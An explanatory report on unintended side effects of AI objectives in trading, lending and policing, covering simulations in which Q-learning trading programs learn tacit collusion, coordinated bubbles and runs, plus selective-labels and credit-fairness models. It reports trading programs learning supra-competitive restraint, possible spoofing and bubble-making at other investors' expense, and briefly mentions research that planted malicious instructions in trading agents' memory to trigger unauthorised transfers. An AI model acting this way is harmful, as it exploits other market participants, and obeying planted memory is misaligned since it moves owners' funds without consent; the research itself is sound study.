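# AI that maximises trading profit, loan profit or police results, and its unintended side effects

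## What trading, lending and policing systems are told to maximise

Financial firms, lenders and police forces use software to make or guide decisions that people once made unaided, such as whether to buy a share, whom to lend to and which streets to patrol. Someone has to specify each system's *objective*, the measure of success that developers build or train it to maximise. In trading it is usually profit, in lending it is repayment or the income from a loan, and in policing it is correct forecasts of crime or correct matches to suspects.

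A *side effect* is a consequence of pursuing an objective that the objective itself does not count. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward does not depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything worth protecting. An objective that covers only one part of a large environment gives the system no reason to protect the rest, so the system may cause major damage for a tiny gain. Side effects can also be beneficial. A trading program that profits by quoting closer buying and selling prices makes trading cheaper for everybody else. The concern is with negative externalities, the economic term for costs that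 fall on people who had no say in the decision.

### Four types of program

The oldest type is the fixed-rule program, in which people write every condition and response. A common example in finance splits a large order into pieces in proportion to the market's trading volume, so that the buyer pays close to the day's average price.

A statistical prediction model is trained on past cases whose outcomes are known. The developer's software adjusts the weight on each input until the model's estimates are close to those outcomes. The model then estimates new outcomes, such as a share price one second ahead or the chance that a loan applicant will default (fail to repay as agreed). This training improves the accuracy of the estimates, which affect profit only when a person or another piece of software acts on them.

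Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that earned more reward are repeated. The Dutch markets supervisor, the AFM, gives an example in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, its report on a 2022 investigation. A trading firm wants to choose a price for its next order. In past runs, buy orders at the fifth-best price on offer contributed most to profit, so the trained model places them there. No person wrote that rule, which matters for side effects because an engineer can object to a written rule before anyone uses it, but may discover a learned tactic only after it has worked.

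A language-model agent uses a large language model to read information, such as news and prices, and choose actions, such as orders to buy or sell. Many of these agents also store a record of earlier decisions and consult it before making the next one.

### Trading

A trading program takes in prices, recent trades and the order book, which lists unmatched offers to buy and sell. Some programs also use news, social media posts or satellite images. Some programs choose what to buy and sell. Others, known as execution programs, carry out a decision that a pension fund or asset manager has already made, and choose only when, where and in what portions to trade. According to AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the typical objective is short-term profit for programs that choose what to trade and low execution cost for execution programs. Neither objective includes the interests of other investors,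 such as the savers behind a pension fund, or of anyone who relies on the market price to judge what a company is worth.

In 2022, several of the firms that AFM questioned already used prediction models on a large scale, mostly to forecast an instrument's price from the state of the order book. AFM found no reinforcement learning, though some firms said it might come into use soon. It had questioned only some high-frequency firms, which trade over extremely short horizons, and warned that the findings did not represent even high-frequency trading as a whole. By April 2026, AFM described self-learning programs for execution and price forecasting as a present concern. It said fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread" and usually subject to human-designed approvals.

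Research on such agents is well ahead of their use. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to the end of September 2026 and kept 185 studies. In 80 of them, researchers let a system choose trades and measured the results on past prices, in a simulation or benchmark, or in live trading. Only 47 of those 80 reported explicit transaction costs, and a profit that ignores these costs is weak evidence that a firm could earn it.

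### Lending

*Objective unfairness* (Ramadorai, 2019) says that lenders care mainly about getting repaid. A lender's model estimates an applicant's risk of default from facts such as income, job security and earlier borrowing. The lender uses this estimate to approve or refuse the loan and to set the interest rate. Conventional models compare the applicant with statistical benchmarks, while machine-learning models search large files of past loans for the most similar borrowers and base the estimate on whether they repaid.

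Ramadorai and three co-authors compared a machine-learning model with a conventional one on nine million US mortgages approved between 2009 and 2013. The machine-learning model predicted default more accurately. It rated about 65 per cent of white and Asian borrowers as better risks than the conventional model did, compared with about 50 per cent of black and Hispanic borrowers, although race was not among the inputs. Ramadorai concludes that a lender that cares only about financial gain can do social harm without meaning to. The harm falls on applicants who would have repaid but got no loan, and on borrowers who pay a higher rate than their conduct would justify.

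Statistical prediction is still the standard method in lending. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites the US company Upstart, which uses machine learning to predict ability to pay. It is much harder to establish how widely lenders use reinforcement learning or language-model agents in real loan decisions as of 2026, because vendors of decision software rarely disclose their inputs or methods, as the same paper notes.

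### Policing

Police software uses records of past incidents with their times and places, people's arrest histories, and sometimes photographs. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from the US think tank R Street Institute, traces the field to the late 2000s and to a 2013 guide by the research organisation RAND Corporation. RAND divided the work into four tasks: predicting where and when crimes will happen, predicting who will commit them, predicting who the victims will be, and identifying who committed past crimes. In practice, two kinds of system developed, one that ranks places and one that ranks people. The software produces a map of streets to patrol, a list of names, or a possible suspect, and an officer decides what to do.

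A police force wants less crime and more solved cases rather than profit, but the developer trains the software for a different objective, which is to produce forecasts that agree with later police records. Statistical prediction models and simpler fixed formulas suit this work because all four tasks are forecasts or matches. The objective omits the effects on people whom officers stop, search or arrest without good cause, and on residents of both the streets that are heavily patrolled and the streets that patrols leave.

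### Three routes to a side effect

The most direct side effect is a cost to outsiders. Suppose a pension fund buys a large block of shares in small portions over a day. A self-learning program may detect the pattern and learn that buying just ahead of it is profitable. The price then rises before the fund has finished, so the fund pays more for the remaining shares. The program needs no inside information, and its objective includes its own profit but not the fund's loss. AFM presents this as a risk but does not quantify it.

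Side effects can also come from a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what is really wanted. Arrests are a common proxy for crime. Suppose two groups commit 100 offences each, and police make arrests for 20 offences in one group and 40 in the other. A model trained on arrests will rate the second group as twice as dangerous, and a check against later arrests will seem to confirm it. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) explains that a higher arrest rate means a higher probability of re-arrest but not necessarily more re-offending, so a test that assumes equal arrest rates makes a risk score look fairer than it is. The paper corrects for this by dividing arrests by an arrest rate estimated from national surveys. In the example, that gives 20/0.2 and 40/0.4, or 100 offences in both groups, if the surveys are accurate.

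The gap in the example is plausible. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), some criminologists estimate that US police are on average more than twice as likely to arrest a Black person as a white person for an offence.

A system's decisions can also change its data or the people they affect. In a *feedback loop*, the decisions produce the data that guide the next ones. This often begins with *selective observation*, seeing outcomes only where the system acted. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it approved them. Police find some crimes only where officers patrol, and a forecast trained on those crimes can send officers back to the same streets. Computer scientists call selective observation the selective labels problem, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring and financial audits.

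Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly this can go with a deliberately extreme case, told here as a loan example. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have some trait, say a short credit history, which the model codes as x = −1, and the rest have x = +1. The model's score is θx, where the weight θ can be anything from 0 to a maximum B, and the lender approves everyone who scores zero or more. If the lender could see all the outcomes, the average error of the model would be

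0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^−θ),

which is lowest at θ = 0, where everyone gets a loan. But a lender that starts with any positive θ approves only the applicants with x = +1. All of them repay. On those data the error is just log(1 + e^−θ), which keeps falling as θ grows, so retraining pushes the weight up to B. The lender goes on refusing nine good borrowers in ten, and its own records show a perfect model.

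Lenders have long known that they can't see whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes "reject inference", a family of methods that guess these missing outcomes, for instance by extrapolating from approved applicants. How accurate the guesses are depends on how closely the two groups resemble each other. Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying and train the model for the worst case within it. In their lending experiments, this worked almost as well as retraining with every outcome known.

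Even when the data are complete, people may change in response to a decision. If a model predicts that a borrower is likely to default and the lender therefore charges a high interest rate, the larger payments may cause the default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls such loops self-fulfilling, and calls them self-negating when the reaction prevents the predicted outcome, as when a patrol deters a burglary that software forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives traffic forecasts as an everyday example of a self-negating loop.

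Retraining on fresh data does not always make matters worse. Valdrighi and colleagues start from a theorem showing that, when all outcomes are visible, repeated retraining converges if εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε measures how strongly the population shifts when the model changes, β how sensitive the training error's slope is to changes in the data, and γ how steeply that error curves around its minimum. The resulting model is the best one for the population it has produced. This helps the lender's accuracy, but the theorem does not address whether borrowers are better off.

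### Malfunction and misuse

A side effect arises when a system pursues its objective as specified. In a malfunction, the system fails to do so, for example because a coding error sends the same order a thousand times. Amodei and colleagues call both "accidents", because their definition covers badly chosen objectives as well as mistakes in training and implementation. In deliberate misuse, a person wants the harmful result or knowingly accepts it. AFM describes attackers who plant false material in the data that trading models use. It also describes researchers who put malicious instructions into the stored memory of cryptocurrency-trading agents. The agents could then transfer funds without authorisation.

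The same conduct can be deliberate manipulation or an unintended side effect. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders to move the price without intending to trade on them. A trader who programs a system to spoof is manipulating the market. But a self-learning program may start spoofing simply because it is profitable, in which case the spoofing is a side effect of the profit objective, whatever its legal status.

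Real episodes are even less clear-cut. In April 2025 an X account with about 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, went from a 4.7 per cent loss to a 3.4 per cent gain, before the White House denied the story. The post may have been a lie or a mistake. Programs that trade on headlines were working as intended, though failing to check the source looks like a design fault. AFM treats the episode as a feedback loop among trading models, but it is impossible to tell from the index alone how much of the buying came from programs. The 2010 flash crash, a steep fall in US share prices that largely reversed within minutes, raises the same difficulty.

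### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical model or simulation shows what follows from its assumptions. The example of the nine refused borrowers proves that retraining can fail completely, but it doesn't show how many banks are in that position. A laboratory experiment shows how an actual program behaves in a setting that the experimenter built, which may lack real money or rivals who respond. In a randomised trial, chance decides which districts, staff or applicants get the system, so a difference in outcomes too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the system, at least in that place and with those staff. However, Liu and colleagues describe a trial in which most employment caseworkers ignored the software recommendations they were given access to, so it could reveal little about whether the advice was good.

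Records of systems in use have the scale and stakes that experiments lack, but comparing the years before and after a system arrived also picks up everything else that changed. Records can also leave out relevant cases. Liu and colleagues report that testing a credit model only on approved applicants misstates how accurate and fair it is for all applicants. Firms and supervisors can describe what outsiders cannot inspect, but their testimony depends on who answers and how the question is put. The AFM noticed that a firm might deny using machine learning in its trading, then say yes when asked whether its programs use a price or volatility estimate from a machine-learning model.

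## Models of trading programs that learn from profit

Economists have built simulated markets to find out what a program might learn from profit alone. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put reinforcement-learning programs into such a market and let each one trade for its own profit. After millions of rounds, the programs were trading less on what they knew than competing traders would. This earned them supra-competitive profits, meaning more than they would have earned by competing. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages.

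In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) argued for experiments on software because data on real trading programs are scarce and mathematics can rarely predict how several learning programs will affect one another. He also argued that results from these experiments carry over to real markets better than results from human volunteers. That holds only as far as firms run software similar to that in the experiments, and AFM found no reinforcement learning at the trading firms it questioned in 2022.

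In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that programs setting the prices of competing goods could learn to keep them high, because a price cut by one program led its rival to cut prices too. Their simulated market contained almost no uncertainty. In a securities market, a trader sees the price but not who moved it, and much of the movement comes from people trading for unrelated reasons. Dou and colleagues investigated whether trading programs could still learn to cooperate despite this uncertainty.

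### The simulated market

The starting point is a standard model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. It has one informed speculator, a trader who knows something about an asset's value that the price does not yet reflect. It also has noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to the value. A market maker sees only the total of their orders and uses it to set the price. A larger order lets the speculator profit on more shares, but it also pushes the price towards the true value, which reduces the profit per share.

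In most of their experiments, Dou and colleagues have two informed speculators trade repeatedly. In each period, the speculators trade a new asset that expires at the end of the period, much like an option on its last day. The asset's value v varies randomly around an average v̄, and both know v exactly.

The new model also contains "information-insensitive" investors, such as retail traders who follow chart patterns and pension funds hedging a short-term risk. They buy when the price is below v̄ and sell when it is above, whatever the asset is worth this time. Their demand is

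z = −ξ(p − v̄),

where p is the price and ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how strongly they respond to it. The market maker then chooses the price that minimises the expected value of

(y + z)² + θ(p − v)²,

where y is the combined order of speculators and noise traders. The squared sum is the cost of holding whatever the other traders do not take off the market maker's hands, and the term with θ is the penalty for a wrong price. If ξ is large, the market maker mostly balances orders, and the price is close to v̄ + y/ξ. If ξ is near zero, the price is the market maker's best guess of the asset's value given the orders, as in Kyle's original model.

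A small example shows why speculators can earn more by each buying less. Suppose two speculators trade an asset worth $12 more than average, and its price starts at the average and rises by $1 for each share they buy. If both buy 4 shares, the price rises by $8, so each earns $4 a share, or $16. If both buy 3, the price rises by only $6 and each earns $18. But if one buys 4 while the other buys 3, the margin is $5 a share, so the larger buyer earns $20 and the smaller one $15. Competing traders therefore end up buying 4 shares each, while a cartel, which maximises joint profit, would choose 3. The cartel also leaves the price $6 below the asset's true value, compared with $4 under competition.

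### How a program learns what to order

The programs use Q-learning, a simple method on which many later reinforcement-learning systems build. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each action it can take. Each entry, known as a Q-value, is an estimate of the profit from taking that action in that situation, including the profit that follows later. After each trade, the program revises a single entry:

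new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

Here s is the situation, x the order, π the profit just made and s′ the next situation. The last term, max Q(s′, x′), is the highest estimate in the row for s′. The learning rate α, which Dou and colleagues call the forgetting rate, is the weight given to the latest result. They usually set it to 0.01, or 1 per cent. The discount factor ρ, usually 0.95, sets the weight given to later profit.

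A program observes last period's price, last period's asset value and the current asset value. It has no information about how the market maker sets prices, how many rivals it has or what they ordered. With 31 price levels, 10 levels for each asset value and 15 possible order sizes, its table has 46,500 entries.

The program starts by choosing orders mostly at random, because if it always chose the order with the highest estimate, it would never find out whether the others are better. The share of random orders then falls gradually towards zero, allowing about 1.3 million random tries of each order size on average. A session ends only when no program's preferred orders have changed for a million periods in a row. That took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, and each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions.

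### Profits and losses

With many information-insensitive investors (ξ = 500) and little noise, the programs earned about 10 per cent more than competing speculators would. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel, they scored about 0.75. The percentage gain is modest because even a perfect cartel of two speculators earns only an eighth more than two competitors in a market like this one, as with the $18 and $16 above. In the model's units, each speculator would earn about 49 under competition and 55 in a cartel, according to the formulas, and each program earned about 54.

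The source of this profit changed with market conditions. In the table, σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. The figures are averages that Dou and colleagues report. The market maker roughly broke even in every case.

| Market | Each program | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 500, σ = 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| ξ = 500, σ = 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
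| ξ = 500, σ = 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| ξ = 5, σ = 2 | +0.54 | negligible | −1.08 |

Most of these losses would occur without any cooperation, because people who trade against better-informed speculators lose money. In the market with little noise, two competing speculators would take about 98 from the information-insensitive investors. The programs took 108, so their restraint accounts for roughly 10 of that.

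The other side effects fall on the whole market. Dou and colleagues measure how much of the order flow comes from informed traders, how far the average price is from the asset's value, and how easily the market absorbs a noise trader's order. All three got worse as the programs' extra profit grew. They calculate the first measure by dividing the variance of the speculators' orders by that of the noise traders' orders. In the dollar example, cutting total purchases from 8 shares to 6 lowers that ratio by 44 per cent. Other investors, and anyone else who relies on the price, can then learn less from it about what the asset is worth. Increasing competition from two programs to nine made prices more informative and the market more liquid, relative to a perfect cartel of the same size.

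### Restraint that depends on watching the price

When noise is low and there are many information-insensitive investors, the programs restrain one another's trading through the price. In the dollar example, a rise of $6 means both speculators bought 3 shares, and a rise of $7 means one of them bought 4. If noise traders move the price by only a few cents, these two cases can't be confused.

In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter worked out how rival firms could use a price as this kind of signal. In a price-trigger strategy, each trader holds back as long as the price stays near the level it would have if everyone held back. If the price goes well past that level, everyone trades aggressively for a while and earns less. The risk of those lower profits makes it unprofitable to grab the extra $2.

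Q-learning programs cannot reason about a rival's plans, so they reach this pattern by trial and error. Early on, large orders have the highest estimated profit. Against a rival that orders at random and averages 3.5 shares, buying 4 earns $18 and buying 3 earns $16.50. As random orders become rarer, all the programs place large orders at once and earn less than they had estimated, so their estimates for large orders fall in every situation. Eventually a smaller order has the highest estimate in situations where the last price moved only moderately. Once all the programs place smaller orders there, prices keep moving moderately, the same situations recur, and the higher profits reinforce the choice. After a strong price move, a large order still has the highest estimate, and placing it acts as the punishment even though the programs have no concept of punishment.

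Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the trained programs. When the noise order was 0.25 per cent of a program's usual order, the programs did not react. At 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount each time, and less aggressively in the period after that. A price trigger would produce this kind of reaction, which starts only above a certain size of disturbance and does not grow with it.

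They also forced one program to trade too much for a single period. It gained and its rival lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. In the most convincing test, they hid last period's price from the programs, and the programs' extra profit fell to zero.

Dou and colleagues prove that price triggers cannot sustain cooperation when noise is high, because a price rise could then come from anyone. They also prove that price triggers fail when there are few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then works out the asset's value from the orders, so speculators must trade very cautiously to keep any margin, and even a little noise dominates the price. Where price triggers do work, the extra profit is larger when the programs put more weight on future earnings, as expected if the threat of a later loss keeps them cooperating.

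### Restraint that begins with bad luck

The programs also earned profits above the competitive level in noisy markets, although they could learn almost nothing about each other from the price. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a bias in how the programs learn. The researchers call the price-trigger result "artificial intelligence" and the result in noisy markets "artificial stupidity".

Suppose a program values an aggressive strategy at 10 and a restrained one at 8, and suppose both estimates are correct. To keep the sum short, ignore later profits and set the learning rate at 0.1. Now noise traders happen to buy at the same moment as the program. They drive up the price it pays, and it loses 20. Its new estimate for the aggressive strategy is

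0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

The restrained strategy, at 8, now looks better, so the program switches to it. After one bad result, the program has dropped the strategy that is actually better. Because it no longer uses that strategy, it gets no new results that could correct the estimate of 7.

Good luck does not have the same lasting effect, because the program keeps using a strategy it overestimates and so corrects the estimate. A profit of 40, which is as far above the average of 10 as the loss of 20 was below it, raises the estimate for the aggressive strategy to 13. Ordinary profits of 10 then bring it down to 12.7, 12.4 and eventually close to 10. Lasting underestimates affect aggressive strategies most, because their orders are larger. If noise adds $10 to the share price, a buyer of 4 shares pays $40 more and a buyer of 3 pays $30 more.

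Random orders can in principle correct the estimate, since four average results would raise it from 7 back above 8. But random orders become rarer as training goes on, and in a noisy market any one of them may bring another heavy loss. A lower learning rate also helps. At 0.01, a single loss of 20 lowers the estimate only from 10 to 9.7, and it would take seven such losses in a row to push it below 8. But long runs of bad luck do occur over millions of periods. Dou and colleagues report in their March 2025 draft that a higher learning rate increases both the bias and the profit that comes from it.

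The mistake raises profits when both programs make it. In the dollar example, a speculator who buys 3 shares while its rival buys 4 earns $15 instead of $16, but if both buy 3, each earns $18. The researchers again forced one program to trade more aggressively for one period, this time in a noisy market. It made a larger profit at its rival's expense, and the rival did not respond. In the next period, the program still went back to its smaller order.

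This bias can appear when noise is high. It can also appear at any noise level if there are few information-insensitive investors. More noise strengthens the bias but weakens a price trigger, so profits were highest when noise was very low or very high. The weight on future earnings made almost no difference. A regulation that limited what programs can remember might disrupt price triggers, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make the learning bias worse.

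The profit figures in noisy markets call for caution because the programs could choose only from a narrow range of orders, from slightly less than a cartel member would place to slightly more than a competitor would. In the dollar example, the range is roughly 3 to 4 shares, and two programs that chose at random within it would average about $17.40 each, which is already about 0.7 on the scale from competition to cartel. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the programs have learned to hold back. The hidden-price result resolves this concern for quiet markets, because the programs reached the competitive outcome when they had no signal to watch. In the noisy market with ξ = 500, random choice would earn each program about 53, and the trained programs earned about 54. The case for a bias there rests more on the explanation of how the estimates go wrong than on the size of the profits.

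### Is it collusion, and would it happen outside the simulation?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the Wharton paper's use of the word "collusion". He argues that colluding means making a secret agreement, and that the word suggests wrongdoing. He counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in the paper, even though, according to its abstract, there was no agreement, communication or intent.

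Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, requiring that the traders earn more than they would in competition and that each could make a quick gain at the others' expense by no longer holding back. Both conditions hold in the simulations. Competing speculators also limit their orders to protect their margin, so Dou and colleagues count only restraint beyond that level as collusion. Brown's definition is closer to the legal one. US antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, so two firms whose programs learned this restraint separately might not break competition law. But the investors on the other side of the trades would lose the same amount whether or not it is called collusion, so Brown's objection is more about blame and legal liability than harm.

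Brown's point is stronger against the learning bias than against the price trigger. The price trigger at least resembles a cartel, because programs that deviate face retaliation. In the noisy market, several programs make the same error and none retaliates. Dou and colleagues concede that Calvano and colleagues might not count this as collusion.

Hao Yang of the Swiss Finance Institute discussed the paper at a workshop on AI in finance at IESE, a business school. Yang (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether the trained programs' behaviour matches the equilibria of economic theory, which are sets of strategies that no trader has reason to change. In quiet markets the match is close but incomplete. Dou and colleagues found that small changes of strategy would not raise profit, but the programs do not meet the full theoretical standard, which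 requires every threat to be worth carrying out when the time comes. In noisy markets the programs meet a weaker standard, which requires a trader's estimates to be right only about the actions it takes and allows them to be badly wrong about actions it never tries.

Yang's question concerns programs that have finished learning, and learning takes a long time. If a program traded once every millisecond through a 6.5-hour trading day, 20 million periods would take less than a day, but 50 billion would take more than eight years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms do not train such programs on live markets, and that hedge funds often train them in simulated markets before using them. This shortens the wait, but a hedge fund's program would learn against whatever rivals its simulator contains and might meet quite different ones in the market. The programs in the paper, by contrast, learned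 by trading against one another throughout their training.

The programs are also identical and very simple. In the March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues call sameness "instrumental, though not necessary" for both kinds of collusion, and give two reasons to expect firms to use similar programs. The first is that trading firms may build on similar underlying models, much as many online retailers get their pricing software from the same supplier. The second is that firms would all keep basic algorithms because, if one switched to a better one, its rivals would do the same until nobody earned much. This second argument is hard to accept as it stands, because it assumes that firms will give up an immediate advantage for the sake of joint profits, which is the behaviour that needs explaining.

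Dou and colleagues were revising the paper for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025. In that month's version, they report that their results held across a reasonable range of learning rates and of schedules for the random orders, and when the market maker also used Q-learning. An online appendix covers the cases that bear more directly on similarity between the programs, in which the programs have unequal learning rates or learn their own. Giving the programs more information, such as a longer price history, strengthened price-trigger cooperation. Dou and colleagues do not show what happens when a Q-learning program trades against a completely different kind of trader, and they name more advanced algorithms and markets built from real data as the next step. They describe Q-learning as widely used in practice and point to an order type with reinforcement learning that Nasdaq, the US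 stock exchange, introduced with regulators' approval. Neither point shows that two trading firms have ever learned to hold back together.

### Programs that plan ahead

In the market described so far, every asset expires after one period, so no price can build up over time. A later paper by the same three economists, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), allows prices to build up. It describes programs that take into account how an order placed now will change the prices they can trade at later. Ordinary Q-learning picks up such effects only through repeated experience. The new programs add a planning module to reinforcement learning, a method Goldstein calls "coupled Q-learning".

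The market contains a few informed speculators and two other groups. Positive-feedback investors buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Arbitrageurs bet against prices that look wrong, but they can trade only limited amounts. If they had unlimited money, they would sell as soon as a price rose above the asset's value, and the speculators' tactic would fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that a share is worth $100. The speculators all buy heavily at once, paying $104 on average and pushing the price to $108. Trend-followers see the rise and start buying, which pushes the price to $118. The speculators then sell to them at an average of $111, making $7 a share, and the trend-followers bear the loss when the price falls back. The same plan works in reverse. Speculators can sell short, drive the price below the asset's value, and buy the shares back from trend-followers who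 are selling. Dou calls this a negative bubble.

Cooperating on such a plan is harder than cooperating on steady restraint. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator wants to sell before the others do, so an agreement that suited everyone at the start no longer does. Economists call this time inconsistency. The threat of punishment is also weak, because if a speculator abandons the plan early and no large bubble forms, the others have little left to withhold from it. Dou's programs nevertheless coordinated both the buying and the selling without communicating, using what he calls compounded price-trigger rules.

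In the earlier model, the side effect was that prices moved too little because the programs traded too cautiously. In this one, prices overshoot and then reverse sharply, and the market becomes more volatile. But the programs settled on these tactics when trend-following was strong, so the danger in a real market depends on how many investors chase prices and how much money is available to bet against them.

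### When learning makes everyone run

The learning bias that raised profits in the noisy market can also lose the programs money. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, European Central Bank Research Bulletin, May 2026) studies Q-learning programs that act as investors in a mutual fund. Each program decides whether to redeem its shares for cash or stay invested. The fund may fail if the economy is weak or too many investors redeem.

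Whether an investor should redeem depends on the state of the economy. If it is weak enough, the fund fails whatever the investors do. If it is strong enough, the fund survives even when everyone redeems, so nobody has a reason to. In between, it is sensible for each investor to do what the others do. The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even when the economy was strong. Language models playing the same game did not redeem in a strong economy, though they were harder to predict in the middle range.

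In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) explain the mass redemption by the "hot stove effect", a term from research on how organisations learn. A cat that has sat on a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either. Similarly, the risk of default leads the Q-learning investors to redeem too much. Staying invested usually pays well but sometimes pays nothing, while redeeming pays a smaller, certain sum. Suppose a successful period pays 10 and redeeming pays 8. With a learning rate of 0.1, three defaults in close succession cut the estimate for staying from 10 to 9, then 8.1, then about 7.3. That is below the 8 from redeeming, so the program starts to redeem and gets no more results from staying that might change its estimate.

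In Dou and colleagues' noisy market, programs that avoided the risky option earned more as a group, at other traders' expense, whereas the programs in the fund are worse off. Anand and colleagues distinguish this result from collusion because the programs coordinate on an outcome that is bad for all of them. The programs fail at their own objective and also make the fund less stable.

The researchers then gave each investor its own imprecise information about the economy, which, according to economic theory, should help investors settle on one course of action. The language models' choices converged. The Q-learning investors kept redeeming as before because their choices depended on past payoffs, not on the quality of their information. Anand and colleagues suggest that markets may also need circuit breakers, rules that halt trading during a steep fall.

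## Models of lenders that approve by expected profit

When a borrower repays a loan, the lender earns interest and the borrower's credit record often improves. A lender that pursues only profit therefore does not necessarily harm its customers. Whether it does depends largely on how much each side would lose from a default.

### The lender's threshold and the borrower's

Suppose a lender gains g if a borrower repays and loses l if the borrower defaults. If the probability of repayment is p, the lender's expected profit is

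pg − (1 − p)l,

which is positive when p is above l/(g + l). Take a one-year loan of $100 at 10 per cent interest, and suppose the lender would recover $60 from a defaulter. Then g is $10 and l is $40, so the lender approves anyone whose repayment probability is above 40/50, or 0.8. If it charges 40 per cent interest instead, g is also $40 and the threshold falls to 0.5. Only the ratio of loss to gain matters, and it is 4 for the cheaper loan and 1 for the dearer one. (These sums ignore the lender's running costs.)

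Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, set the borrower's own gain or loss beside the lender's. They measure it by the borrower's credit score, which goes up after repayment and down after default. In their simulations the rise is 75 points and the fall is 150, so the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

This is positive when p is above 2/3. The table applies both formulas to three borrowers.

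| Repayment probability | Lender's expected profit at 10% interest | Lender's expected profit at 40% interest | Borrower's expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −$10 | +$8 | −15 |
| 0.75 | −$2.50 | +$20 | +18.75 |
| 0.9 | +$5 | +$32 | +52.5 |

The cheaper lender refuses the borrower at 0.75, who would gain 18.75 points on average, while the more expensive lender approves the borrower at 0.6, who would lose 15 points on average. Both lenders are following their objectives correctly, and the harm to the borrowers is a side effect.

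Liu and colleagues rule out the harmful approval by assuming that any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. This is true here if the lender's loss is more than twice its gain. They justify the assumption on the grounds that a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when the borrower repays. Under this assumption, a lender maximising profit never lowers a group's average score. The 40 per cent loan breaks the assumption, as would any loan with a high enough interest rate or good enough collateral. So the proof is reassuring about ordinary bank loans but offers little reassurance about expensive credit, where harmful approvals are the bigger worry.

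In the model, a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged, so only people who get loans can improve their scores. If a lender wrongly refuses more people in one group than in another, the harm is a growing gap between the groups.

### Fairness rules that lead to too much lending

One way to close such a gap is to impose a fairness rule on the lender. Demographic parity requires it to approve the same share of applicants in each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in each group. The lender still maximises profit within the rule. Liu and colleagues show that either rule can harm the group it is meant to help.

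Suppose the lender with the 0.8 threshold has 900 applicants in a large group and 100 in a small one. Each applicant has a repayment probability of either 0.9 or 0.5, and the share at 0.9 is 70 per cent in the large group and 20 per cent in the small one. Without a rule, the lender approves only the applicants at 0.9, and the small group's average score rises by 10.5 points. Under demographic parity, the lender could approve 20 per cent of each group, but it would give up 450 profitable loans in the large group, so it earns more by approving 70 per cent of both. In the small group, 50 of those loans go to people with an even chance of repaying, and the group's average score falls by about 8 points. The smaller the group, the less the lender loses on these loans relative to its profit from the large group.

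Equal opportunity would do slightly more damage here because it would require about 58 of these bad loans. With other distributions it does less damage than demographic parity, and Liu and colleagues found no general rule about which is safer. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. If that group contains a few very safe borrowers and many very risky ones, a profit-maximising lender may already approve a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in the other. The rule then allows the lender to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group.

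Liu and colleagues also ran the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18 per cent Black and 82 per cent white. When the lender's loss was four times its gain, demographic parity led to so many loans to Black borrowers that their average score fell. Equal opportunity had about the same effect on their scores as plain profit maximisation. When the loss was ten times the gain, the lender was so cautious that neither rule increased lending enough to lower the average. The scores and repayment rates came from real records, but the researchers chose the 75-point and 150-point score changes and the lender's gains and losses. The result is therefore a calculation of what could happen, not an observed fall in these borrowers' scores.

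A fairness rule looks much better if the lender underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. In the example, suppose the small group's riskier members repay with probability 0.75 but the lender estimates 0.5. The same 50 extra loans now raise the group's average score by about 20 points, nearly twice the increase without the rule. A regulator therefore needs to know how accurate the lender's estimates are to tell whether demographic parity will help.

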